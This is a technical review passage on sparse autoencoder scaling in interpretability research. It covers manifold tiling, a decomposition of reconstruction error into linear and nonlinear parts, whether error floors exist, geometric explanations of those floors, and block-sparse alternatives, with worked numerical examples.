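Splitting would be a much bigger problem if a single feature could use an almost unlimited number of latents. A feature manifold, such as a circle, might allow this. An SAE can cover a circle with a few broad latents or with many narrow ones, each covering a short arc. Michaud and colleagues worked out how this would affect the number of features an SAE finds, by adapting Brill's theory of how neural networks divide their capacity.

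As in their simpler model, feature i occurs with a frequency pᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)). But a single latent is no longer enough for each feature: giving feature i a number nᵢ of latents reduces its loss to nᵢ^(−β). The loss here includes both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. A large β means that a few latents are enough, and a small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly as tiles are added. The SAE has N latents in total and divides them so as to minimise

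p₁n₁^(−β) + p₂n₂^(−β) + p₃n₃^(−β) + …

In the best division, an extra latent must be equally useful wherever it goes. One more latent for feature i lowers the total by about βpᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)), so this quantity has to be the same for every feature. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ = c × i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

Count a feature as found if it gets at least one latent, and let D be the number of features found. The last of them has exactly one latent, so c = D^γ. Adding up all the latents gives

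N = D^γ × (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ))

If β is above α, γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows as D^(1−γ). N is then proportional to D, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found. If β is below α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. N is then proportional to D^γ, which means that

D grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The exponent is below 1, so the share of latents that represent a new feature falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7. By this formula, a dictionary of 1 million latents represents about 7,500 features and one of 100 million represents about 190,000. A third of all the latents represent the most common feature.

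How bad this is depends heavily on α. The next table varies α and keeps β at 0.05. The first two values of α come from how language models scale, on the assumption that features are distributed like the skills in the quantization model. The last value is the top of the range that Michaud and colleagues suggest from the activity of real latents.

| α | Growth exponent of features found | Increase in features from 100 times as many latents |
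|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0.97 | 87 times |
| 0.35 | 0.78 | 36 times |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 25 times |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 17 times |

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold, while every other feature needed just one latent. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

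The balancing rule explains this number. Adding another latent to the manifold is worth βn^(−(1+β)), and finding feature i is worth i^(−1.5) in the same units. With n = 97 million and β = 0.05, the two are equal at i ≈ 2.9 million, and features rarer than that are worth less than another latent on the manifold.

### Does tiling happen in practice?

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of the manifolds. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on artificial manifolds. When the data lay on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05, which is below every value of α in the table.

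But features in real models also vary in strength, so their points lie at different distances from the centre. When the researchers let this distance vary between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped early, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A circle in a plane would then use about four latents, however large the dictionary. The researchers consider this probably the best argument that manifolds don't seriously distort SAE scaling, but they tested only simple shapes and leave the question open.

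The days of the week are a partial exception. In a discussion below their post, Bussmann and Leask reported that the single weekday latent in their smallest GPT-2 dictionary split into latents for individual days in the dictionary with 49,152 latents. A plot of the directions in the larger dictionary showed seven latents for individual days and three that each covered several days. These ten latents are more than the four expected for a circle, but there are only seven days, so this kind of splitting has a limit, unlike the tiling of a continuous curve.

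Heavy tiling should produce many latents that point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found no large group of latents with such close neighbours. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters, so the SAE may have started to tile something there and then stopped. In an image model, a larger share of latents had very close neighbours, though these may be duplicates.

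This check works well for circles but less well for manifolds with more dimensions. If a hundred latents are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring latents have a similarity of 0.998. With ten thousand random directions in eight dimensions, a direction and its nearest neighbour typically have a similarity of only about 0.94, so a dictionary could use thousands of latents on such a manifold without this check detecting it.

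If tiling with β = 0.05 dominated, the total loss would also fall only as N^(−0.05), and halving it would take about a million times as many latents. On the measured scaling curves, reconstruction error falls faster than that, even without allowing for a floor. Slow tiling is therefore unlikely to take up most of today's dictionaries, but it could become important in larger ones, as fewer common features are left to find.

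### What a count of latents can say about features

The number of latents can be higher or lower than the number of features. It is too high when latents represent combinations of features, as with the coloured shapes, where there were nine latents for six features, or when several latents tile one feature. It is too low when rare features are missing, though hedging mixes some of these into other latents. Even when the numbers match, the latents may not correspond to the individual features, as in the absorption experiment with four latents for four features.

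Changes in the count can still be informative if researchers first match latents between the two SAEs. The 657 novel latents in GPT-2 small are better evidence of missing features than the 768 extra latents, and subtracting the number that appear novel between two seeds improves the estimate further. This estimate depends on the similarity threshold and the sparsity of both SAEs.

To tell whether features grow faster than parameters, we need to know whether the share of redundant latents stays constant. If it does, latents and features grow at the same rate, and we can count latents instead of features. If tiling takes up a growing share of latents, counting them overstates the growth in features. With the example's exponent of 0.7, ten times as many latents would mean only about five times as many features.

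The rough estimates from the Qwen comparison had the number of latents growing as the number of parameters to a power between 0.65 and 1.5. Multiplying those exponents by 0.7 gives between 0.46 and 1.05 for features. At the upper end, the number of latents could grow clearly faster than the number of parameters, while the number of features grew only about as fast. Repeating the stitching experiment on models of several sizes, with at least two seeds for each dictionary, would show whether such a correction is needed.

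## What does the remaining error consist of?

In the best-studied case, one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a little under half of the error left by an SAE with 1 million latents is a linear function of the activation. This part shrinks as SAEs grow, apparently because it contains features that only larger SAEs learn. The rest stayed about the same size while the number of latents grew 64-fold. Nobody has fully explained it, but the best current guess is that much of it comes from mistakes the SAE makes with features it has already learned.

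### Predicting the error from the activation

These results come from Engels and colleagues, who studied the reconstruction errors of 329 existing SAEs from Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

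If e = x − x̂ is the error on a token, the three predictions were:

| What they predicted | Formula | What they fitted | R² on new activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error, from the activation | a·x ≈ ‖e‖² | One weight per dimension | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| The error vector, from the activation | Bx ≈ e | A d × d matrix | 0.15 to 0.72 |
| Size of a large dictionary's error, from a small one's | c‖e_small‖² ≈ ‖e_large‖² | A single number | High, but lower the more the sizes differ |

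R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The first two predictions also include a fitted offset.

A simple example shows how a linear function can predict a squared length. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features, which have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are active, and all the model's features are perpendicular. The squared error is 4 if only the first is active, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. Let a = 2w₁ + 3w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the features' directions. In these three cases, the dot product of a with the activation is 2 × 2 = 4, 3 × 3 = 9, and 4 + 9 = 13, so the prediction is exact. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction becomes approximate. We would therefore expect a high R² if the error consisted largely of missing features.

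Engels and colleagues tried simpler predictors: the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's loss. In most layers, these did much worse than the full activation. The token's identity beat the full activation only in the first few layers. Predictions from the activation were weakest in the first and last few layers.

The researchers tested the third prediction on seven dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,000 to 1 million latents and about 60 active per token. The prediction has only one fitted number, so a high score means that large and small dictionaries reconstruct the same tokens badly. This makes it possible to forecast roughly which text a large dictionary will reconstruct badly before training it.

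### Linear and nonlinear error

The second prediction splits the error into the linear error, which is the predicted part, Bx, and the nonlinear error, which is the remainder, e − Bx. Since a least-squares fit leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the prediction, the variances of the two parts add up to the variance of the whole error.

A feature that the dictionary lacks entirely gives purely linear error. In the hand example at the start, the activation x was (4, 2.6, 1.8), and the SAE left out a feature with direction w = (0, 0.8, −0.6). Let B be the matrix that takes the dot product of x with w and multiplies w by the result. The dot product is 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1, so Bx is (0, 0.8, −0.6), which is exactly the error.

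Nonlinear error can come from a feature that is already in the dictionary. Suppose a latent activates only if its feature is stronger than 2, and the feature is equally often at strength 0, 1 and 3. The SAE makes no error at 0 or 3, but at 1 it misses the feature and the error is 1. The best straight-line fit of error against strength accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the error. The feature is still an ordinary direction, so nonlinear error doesn't imply that the model has nonlinear features.

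A cap on the number of active latents can have the same effect even if the dictionary and the encoder are perfect. If a token has 62 active features and the SAE can use only 60 latents, it drops the two weakest. The same feature is then dropped on some tokens but not others, depending on what else is active.

Linear error is also easy to over-interpret. An SAE that always output zero would have an error equal to x, which is a linear function of x with an R² of 1. More generally, a worse SAE leaves more of the activation in its error, and this part is easy to predict from x. That probably helps explain why the R² for the error vector falls as dictionaries get wider or use more active latents. The matrix B also uses every coordinate of the activation, so predicting the error with it doesn't break the error into a few understandable parts.

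Engels and colleagues checked one possible explanation, that SAEs reconstruct activations in the right direction but too short. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If the linear error only corrected this, its cosine similarity with the activation would be close to 1, but it was about 0.5. The shortfall alone isn't evidence of a separate problem, because a reconstruction would also be about 10% too short if it only lacked a perpendicular component with a fifth of the activation's squared length.

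### The part that stays constant

The main finding is that, at fixed sparsity, the nonlinear error as a fraction of the variance of the activations (the nonlinear FVU) stayed roughly constant as dictionary size increased, while the linear error shrank. This held in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The same pattern appeared token by token in a sample of 100 tokens, so it isn't just a result of averaging.

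For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to the total error:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

They put the nonlinear part at a constant 0.122. With 16,384 latents, n^(−0.317) is 0.0461, so the second term is 0.125 and the total is 0.311. With 1,048,576 latents, n^(−0.317) is 0.0123, so the second term is 0.033 and the total is 0.219. The researchers divide these totals into three slices:

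| Slice | Calculation | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 2.708 × n^(−0.317) | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Linear error that persists | 0.186 − 0.122 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | Constant | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total | | 0.311 | 0.219 |

The two linear parts make up 61% of the error for the small dictionary and 44% for the large one. By this fit, halving the error from absent features takes about nine times as many latents. In the table, about 60% of the small dictionary's error is in the two parts that don't shrink as dictionaries grow, which helps explain why small dictionaries predict the errors of large ones so well.

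The split between linear and nonlinear error is measured, but the split of linear error into absent features and persistent error is extrapolated from a fitted floor of 0.186, which is below the error of every dictionary in the series. For the largest dictionary, no measurement separates the 0.033 attributed to absent features from the 0.064 of persistent linear error. Attributing the 0.033 to absent features is also an inference. The researchers reason that a larger dictionary learns more features and that only the linear error shrinks, so the missing features must have been in the linear error.

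It is an assumption that the nonlinear part stays at 0.122 beyond 1 million latents, and it may not be constant even within the measured range. In four other layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although few dictionary sizes were available for those layers. Two middle layers may also not represent a whole model, since Zaher and colleagues found that reconstruction error varies sharply between layers. Finally, Gemma Scope's largest dictionaries were probably undertrained. If poor training adds nonlinear error, it could have hidden a decline.

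The nonlinear part of the error falls when more latents are active, so it is constant only at a given sparsity. The value of 0.122 applies to SAEs with about 60 active latents.

### Where each part might come from

Engels and colleagues propose a model in which the error has three sources:

e = absent features + dense component + introduced error

The dense component is anything in the activation that doesn't fit in a few directions, such as noise. Introduced error arises when the SAE gets the strength or direction of a feature slightly wrong. In this model, absent features and the dense component mostly become linear error, and introduced error mostly becomes nonlinear error. The 0.064 of linear error that persists would then come mainly from the dense component, and the 0.122 of nonlinear error would be mainly introduced error.

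One test used artificial activations with known sources of error. The output of an SAE, which is a sparse sum of known directions, was treated as a new activation and passed through the same SAE again, with some latents removed to simulate absent features. Noise added to the SAE's input simulated a dense component, and noise added to its output simulated introduced error.

| | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
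|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The numbers are correlations between the amount of noise added and the amount the method detected. The method distinguished the two sources well, though it counted a little of the dense noise as introduced error.

The method did not work on sums of random vectors. The researchers generated activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and hid some of the directions to imitate a smaller dictionary. The total explained by the SAE and the linear prediction together should have stayed level, but even without noise it dipped when they hid an intermediate share of the directions. The method therefore depends on the features being arranged in some way that random directions aren't. SAE directions evidently are arranged this way. It is unknown whether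 the model's own features are too, and the artificial test that uses SAE latents as its features can't settle the question.

### Do the two parts really differ?

Three experiments on real activations compared the linear and nonlinear error directly.

The first test repeated the size prediction for each part separately. Across the 329 SAEs, the size of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear error, as would be expected if the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features. But the linear error is by definition a function of the activation, which also makes its size easier to predict.

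For the second, the researchers trained one new SAE on the linear error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents and another on the nonlinear error. Here the two parts were about equal in size, which makes the comparison fairer. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the other had an FVU of 0.59. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B describe 1,000 random latents from each SAE and use the descriptions to predict where the latents would be active. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points better for the SAE trained on linear error.

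Both differences are in line with expectations, but they are small. The second SAE still explained 41% of the nonlinear error. Introduced error could account for this, because if an SAE gets the strengths of a few known features wrong, the resulting error is a sparse sum of those features' directions. A new SAE could learn these directions again, and they would be about as easy to describe as the originals. The experiment therefore can't rule out either missing features or repeated ones.

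The last experiment measured the effect on the model's predictions. The researchers replaced the activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost performance this restored. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, with the linear part perhaps slightly ahead. This is a similarity between the two parts, so it doesn't support the split, but it does show that the nonlinear error matters to the model. (How much harm reconstruction errors do compared with random noise is a separate question.)

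### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

An SAE's encoder picks the active latents in a single step, which is fast but can miss the best combination. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower method that adds latents one at a time and readjusts their strengths. They kept the same dictionary and allowed the same number of active latents per token. They report that the total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, while the nonlinear part barely changed.

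The new fitted curve was 0.136 + 2.342 × n^(−0.272), with a nonlinear part of 0.117. For the dictionary with 1 million latents, the slices compare as follows:

| Slice | Original encoder | Gradient pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Linear error that persists | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.117 |
| Total | 0.219 | 0.190 |

(The fitted totals imply a drop of about 0.03 here and 0.01 for the smallest dictionary, which doesn't quite match the reported 3 to 5%.)

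If the encoder were the main source of nonlinear error, a better search should have removed much more of it. The dictionary itself and the limit on active latents are therefore more likely causes.

The comparison also reveals a problem with dividing the error into three slices. A new encoder can't change which features the dictionary lacks, yet the slice for absent features grew by more than half, and most of the linear error that was supposed to persist disappeared. The fitted floor is apparently too uncertain to separate these two slices, so it is safer to treat them as one.

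The second attempt used SAE reconstructions from neighbouring parts of the model to predict the error at layer 20. The researchers tried reconstructions of the residual stream after layer 19 and of the outputs of layer 20's two components, attention (which moves information between tokens) and the MLP (which processes each token separately). Each reconstruction predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the whole error.

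The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this number is misleading because the nonlinear error, x − x̂ − Bx, already contains the reconstruction x̂. The gain from earlier components is more meaningful and could help researchers who trace a computation through several layers and have to account for the error at each one. But even 10% of the error for a dictionary of 16,000 latents is only about 0.03 of the variance.

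### How reliable are the percentages?

In their abstract, Engels and colleagues put the linear part at about half of the error vector. Shi and colleagues point out that the underlying score is an R² averaged over coordinates, which need not equal the share of the total variance. Suppose the error has variance 9 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and the prediction has an R² of 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The average R² is 0.5, but the prediction accounts for only (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1)/10, or 26%, of the total variance. If the fitted curves use the same kind of average, the estimated sizes of the parts of the error could also differ from their shares of the total variance.

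Massive activations, which can make the FVU look too low, are a less serious problem here than in many other models. Delisle and Tan compared the usual FVU with the FVU outside the dominant direction for several public SAE collections. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the FVU outside that direction was typically only 2 to 5% higher, so an FVU of 0.311 would become at most about 0.33. For Gemma Scope 2, it was typically 2.1 times as high, so anyone repeating the analysis on those newer SAEs would have to deal with the dominant direction first.

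In Delisle and Tan's tests, ordinary SAEs with 64 active latents left 12–33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, depending on the model. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, the SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents to reconstruct the dominant direction. Removing this direction before training cut the remaining error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33% to about 22%. In the other models, it cut the error by less than 5%, so massive activations weren't the main cause of the error there. These dictionaries had only four latents per dimension, and larger ones would probably leave less error.

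### Dictionaries for a single subject

If much of the linear error comes from features too rare to get their own latent, one remedy is to train on text where those features are common. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this with medical text in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). The SAEs for the 9B model had between 16,000 and 1 million latents. They compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones.

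The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every sparsity level. Their latents were also more specific. Some responded to taste sensations or infectious mononucleosis, while the Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison included some for words like "often" and "get".

O'Neill and colleagues then repeated the error analysis on Gemma 2 9B. Both the size of the medical SAEs' errors and the error vectors were less linearly predictable than Gemma Scope's, but the medical SAEs' nonlinear FVU was higher. Suppose a general SAE leaves 0.31 of the variance unexplained, of which 0.12 is nonlinear, and a medical one leaves 0.16, of which 0.13 is nonlinear. The linear part falls from 0.19 to 0.03, while the nonlinear part rises from 0.12 to 0.13. They describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, which fits this pattern. They also describe the nonlinear part as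 smaller, which conflicts with their reported measurement. The results are therefore good evidence that specialised training shrinks the linear part of the error, but not that it shrinks the nonlinear part.

This agrees with the idea that the linear error contains many features that a general dictionary has no room for. It doesn't test whether the nonlinear part stays constant as dictionaries grow, because the researchers also raised the number of active latents from 20 to about 650 as they increased the dictionary size.

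The SAEs may also have had too little training data. They trained on 49 million tokens, about 47 per latent for the largest dictionary, whereas Koriagin and colleagues' dictionaries needed about 1,250 per latent. The widest medical SAEs may therefore have learned their latents inaccurately, which could add nonlinear error. The automated descriptions of the latents also drew on 49 million tokens, almost all of the same dataset. If the reconstruction scores come from the training text too, part of the improvement could be memorisation.

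Specialised dictionaries make it easier to explain a model's behaviour on one subject, but they don't reduce the number of features in the model. Explaining everything the model can do would take many such dictionaries, and all their latents would count towards the total, apart from duplicates.

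## Is there a floor that no dictionary size removes?

Nobody has shown that such a floor exists. In principle, a large enough TopK dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the reported floors are extrapolations from dictionaries of limited size. A narrower, practical claim is that part of the error hardly shrinks over the range of sizes anyone could train. That could happen because the activations contain noise or lie on curved surfaces, or because the SAE has too few active latents.

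### Why the floor is not a theorem

A TopK SAE with one active latent per token would have zero error if it had a latent for every direction in which an activation can point. On any token, the latent with the largest dot product would point exactly along the activation, and its strength could match the activation's length. The error would also be zero with 32 active latents, because 32 almost identical latents could each supply 1/32 of the activation. Gao and colleagues note that in this limit their SAEs would be optimal before any training.

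A language model's loss has a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly, but a sparse autoencoder only has to rebuild a vector that it receives as input. The researchers therefore didn't initially expect a floor in the autoencoder's error, but they included one because the curves fitted much better with it.

This argument requires a dictionary far too large to build. If activations could point in any direction in 768-dimensional space, getting the error below 10% with one active latent would take more than 10^380 latents. At any feasible size, an error that falls slowly enough is as much of a problem as a true floor.

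SAEs that penalise the total strength of their latents have a provable error floor. Suppose the penalty is λ per unit of strength and a latent points exactly along an activation of length r. The best strength s minimises (r − s)² + λs, which gives s = r − λ/2. The reconstruction is therefore too short by λ/2, however many latents there are. With λ = 1 and r = 5, the squared error is 0.25, or 1% of the activation's squared length. Dorrell proves more generally that once no activation has an error longer than λ/2, adding latents can't lower the loss. This floor depends on the researcher's choice of λ, and it doesn't apply to the TopK SAEs for GPT-4.

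### Noise can look like a floor

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error falls more slowly for the less structured ones as the number of latents, n, grows. On pure noise, the extreme case, the error of their SAEs fell only as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) on GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same number of dimensions. Halving the error on noise therefore takes about 34 million (2^25) times as many latents.

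This could produce an apparent floor. As an invented example, suppose the FVU is 0.40 at 10,000 latents, with half from structured activity and half from noise, and that each part falls at the measured rate.

| Latents | Structured part | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 100,000 | 0.110 | 0.182 | 0.292 |
| 1 million | 0.060 | 0.166 | 0.227 |
| 10 million | 0.033 | 0.152 | 0.185 |

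The true error in this example has no floor, yet a power law with a floor of 0.125 passes through the first three totals and misses the fourth by only 0.002.

Zaher and colleagues fitted the usual curve with a floor and three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, to data from six layers of the Gemma 2 models. The curve with a floor was best at five of the six layers, by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. This slightly favours a floor but can't rule out a second power law that falls very slowly.

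Noise probably accounts for only a minority of the floor. Engels and colleagues found that the part most like noise was about a third of the fitted floor, and that it shrank a lot when they changed the encoder. Zaher and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 15 to 26 in these six layers, which also suggests that the share of noise is not large, because noise spread evenly over thousands of dimensions should make that estimate much higher.

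### Why dimension slows progress

Highly structured activations can also be hard to reconstruct if they vary in many directions at once. In the simplest case, the activations lie on a smooth D-dimensional surface and the SAE uses one active latent for each activation. Each of the n latents covers one patch of the surface. A patch's volume is proportional to 1/n, so its width is proportional to n^(−1/D). The error is roughly the distance from an activation to the centre of its patch, so the squared error falls as n^(−2/D).

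A circle has D = 1. If its radius is 1, the average squared error is about 0.033 with 10 evenly spaced latents and 0.008 with 20. With 12 dimensions, progress is far slower:

| | D = 1 | D = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error falls as | n^(−2) | n^(−1/6) |
| Latents needed to halve it | 1.4 times as many | 64 times as many |
| Share left after a thousandfold increase in latents | One millionth | About a third |

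Neither curve has a floor, but over a realistic range the second could easily seem to have one. Real SAEs have more than one active latent, which changes the exponent. Still, Brill's theory, which Michaud and colleagues adapted to SAEs, has the same form. In it, the loss on a D-dimensional manifold falls as n^(−c/D) for some constant c.

### The Geometric Wall study

Zaher and colleagues tested whether geometry explains why some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. Their 844 SAEs comprise 312 for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They measured four properties of each layer, using 50,000 activations from web text:

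- intrinsic dimension, estimated from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours
- curvature, the extra share of variance that lies outside a flat plane when the neighbourhood grows from 30 activations to 200
- tangent variation, or how much that plane turns between neighbouring activations
- heterogeneity, or how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

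They then used a separate set of 50,000 activations to measure how fast the error falls with dictionary size at 50 active latents. Each property on its own explained most of the variation in this exponent between layers:

| Property | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 98% | 93% |
| Tangent variation | 92% | 86% |
| Intrinsic dimension | 88% | 81% |
| Heterogeneity | 85% | 82% |

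These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the geometry and the exponent both change gradually from layer to layer, and almost anything that drifts with depth would correlate with the exponent. To account for this, the researchers held out blocks of neighbouring layers, dropped the layers next to each block, and predicted the exponents in the block from the rest. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together had an R² of 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger. The best curve based on depth alone had −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative value is worse than guessing the average. However, once the researchers fitted a flexible depth curve to all the layers, geometry did not predict the small variation that remained.

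Most layers had only two dictionary sizes, too few to fit a floor, so these exponents describe the whole error, including any floor. A floor makes such an exponent smaller than the exponent for the error above the floor. For example, if the error above the floor falls as n^(−0.39), quadrupling the dictionary cuts the whole error by 42% when there is no floor. If half of the starting error is floor, the cut is only 21%, and the exponent appears to be 0.17.

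This seems to be what happens in Gemma 2 2B, where the three layers with a fitted floor had almost the same exponent for the error above the floor but very different exponents for the whole error. Curvature may therefore predict the whole-error exponent mainly because it predicts the floor.

The direct evidence about floors is limited because only six layers, three in each model, had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. If the floors were in random order, this pattern would appear in both models one time in 36.

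The study used artificial surfaces to separate the effects of dimension and curvature. The researchers started with 150 flat sheets and bent all but 13 by adding 256 waves in random directions. They then trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active, to reconstruct the surfaces. Among the bent surfaces with at least 7 dimensions, curvature explained only 9% of the differences in how fast the error fell as the number of latents grew, far less than dimension did. But curvature explained 51% of the differences in error at 4,096 latents, while dimension explained 23%. The flat sheets had almost no error (below 0.00002).

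The cut-off at 7 dimensions comes from counting directions. A D-dimensional surface has D directions of its own and can bend into up to D(D + 1)/2 more. The maximum total is 27 for 6 dimensions, which 32 active latents can span, but 35 for 7 dimensions, which is too many. For the six Gemma layers, with 15 to 26 dimensions, the formula gives 135 to 377 directions, far more than 50 active latents can span.

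From this, Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that some error would remain even with unlimited latents. This conflicts with the earlier argument about unlimited dictionaries, because the patches shrink toward zero width as latents are added. Within a patch, the distance between a curved surface and a flat plane is proportional to the curvature times the square of the patch's width. In the ideal case, the squared error would fall as n^(−4/D). With 20 dimensions, halving it would take 32 times as many latents, so the error would fall slowly but have no floor. In their conclusion, they claim only that extra latents reduce this error slowly over the sizes they can train.

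There are also reasons to doubt the fitted floors. The largest Gemma Scope dictionaries were probably undertrained, which flattens the curve just as a floor would. Before fitting, the researchers also removed 19 of 212 data points, mostly from the two largest sizes. They removed nine because the error rose with dictionary size, and the other ten because the error fell at an implausible rate or fell faster as size increased. Removing these ten makes a floor easier to find.

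The curvature measure may not isolate curvature either, because it would also rise if activations were sums of many separate features with no curvature. A wider neighbourhood would then include tokens with other features active, and more of the variance would lie outside any small plane.

### Too few active latents

Setting the limit on active latents too low raises the error and can also damage the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE can compensate for such a limit by learning mixtures of correlated features.

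Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1. Each is active alone on 10% of tokens, both are active on 20%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token. If the latents match the features, the squared error is 1 whenever both features are active, which averages 0.20 over all tokens. If the latents point along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the error is 0.36 when one feature is active and 0.04 when both are, which averages 0.08. The dictionary that doesn't match the features therefore has less than half the error of the one that does. If the SAE could use both latents on a token, the matching dictionary would have no error.

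Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE allowed 11 active latents learned every feature correctly. When limited to 5, it learned mixtures of features, with a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. They also prove that when the limit is too low, training moves the SAE away from the true features even if it starts with them. If two features rarely occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, so a latent for French poetry might contain a little of "not Harry Potter".

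Setting the limit on active latents too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. Starting too high and lowering the limit to the right value during training recovered the true features, whereas starting too low and raising it did not.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real model. In the artificial data, the decoder directions overlapped least at the true number, so the researchers measured this overlap in SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and performance on more than 100 classification tasks peaked at about the same point. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents. The estimate of 200 is rough, because the overlap in one Gemma layer barely changed over a wide range of active latents. There may also be no single right number, since with 750 active latents, some latents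 seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

Too low a limit on active latents probably isn't the main cause of GPT-4's fitted floor, because in the joint law that floor falls only slowly as the number of active latents rises. Too low a limit matters more when researchers compare dictionaries, since choosing the one with the lowest error can then mean rejecting the correct one.

### What would reduce the error?

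The possible causes predict different responses to the available remedies.

| Cause | More latents | More active latents | Units with several dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Almost no effect | Small effect, with no meaning in the added latents | Little effect |
| Curved surfaces with many dimensions | Slow improvement | Large improvement once they span the directions in which the surface bends | Large improvement if each surface fits into a small flat space |
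| Too few active latents | Lower error, partly through mixtures | Large improvement in both error and latents | Some improvement, because one unit can replace several latents |

Researchers have tried choosing the number of active latents separately for each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a 2025 method that adds latents until their combined length is close to the activation's. This method tends to use far more latents than most researchers consider practical.

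Several 2026 papers instead change the unit of explanation. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer for image models. In the version that *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes, the dictionary consists of blocks, each made of a few perpendicular directions. The encoder projects the activation onto the space each block spans, keeps the k longest projections, and adds them to form the reconstruction. A block with two dimensions can rebuild every point on a circle exactly, whereas 20 ordinary latents with one active at a time left an error of 0.008.

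One difficulty is that the researcher has to choose the block size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that shrinks the directions a block doesn't need, so the block's effective size can adapt to the feature. The paper also proves that, for a single feature, one block with at least as many dimensions as the feature can represent it, and that the best solution recovers the space the feature occupies.

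Another approach is to train an ordinary SAE and group its latents afterwards. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses co-activation patterns to find groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias. For colours and days of the week, projecting activations onto the directions of a group's latents reproduced the manifold's shape better than the latents' strengths did. Grouping can reduce the number of things to explain, but it can't reduce the error because it doesn't change the reconstruction.

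An SAE with 32 active blocks of four dimensions uses 128 numbers to describe a token, so a fair comparison is between its error and that of an SAE with 128 active latents. The block description would still be shorter, because with 1 million directions in total, specifying which 32 blocks are active takes about 460 bits, compared with about 1,840 bits for 128 separate latents.

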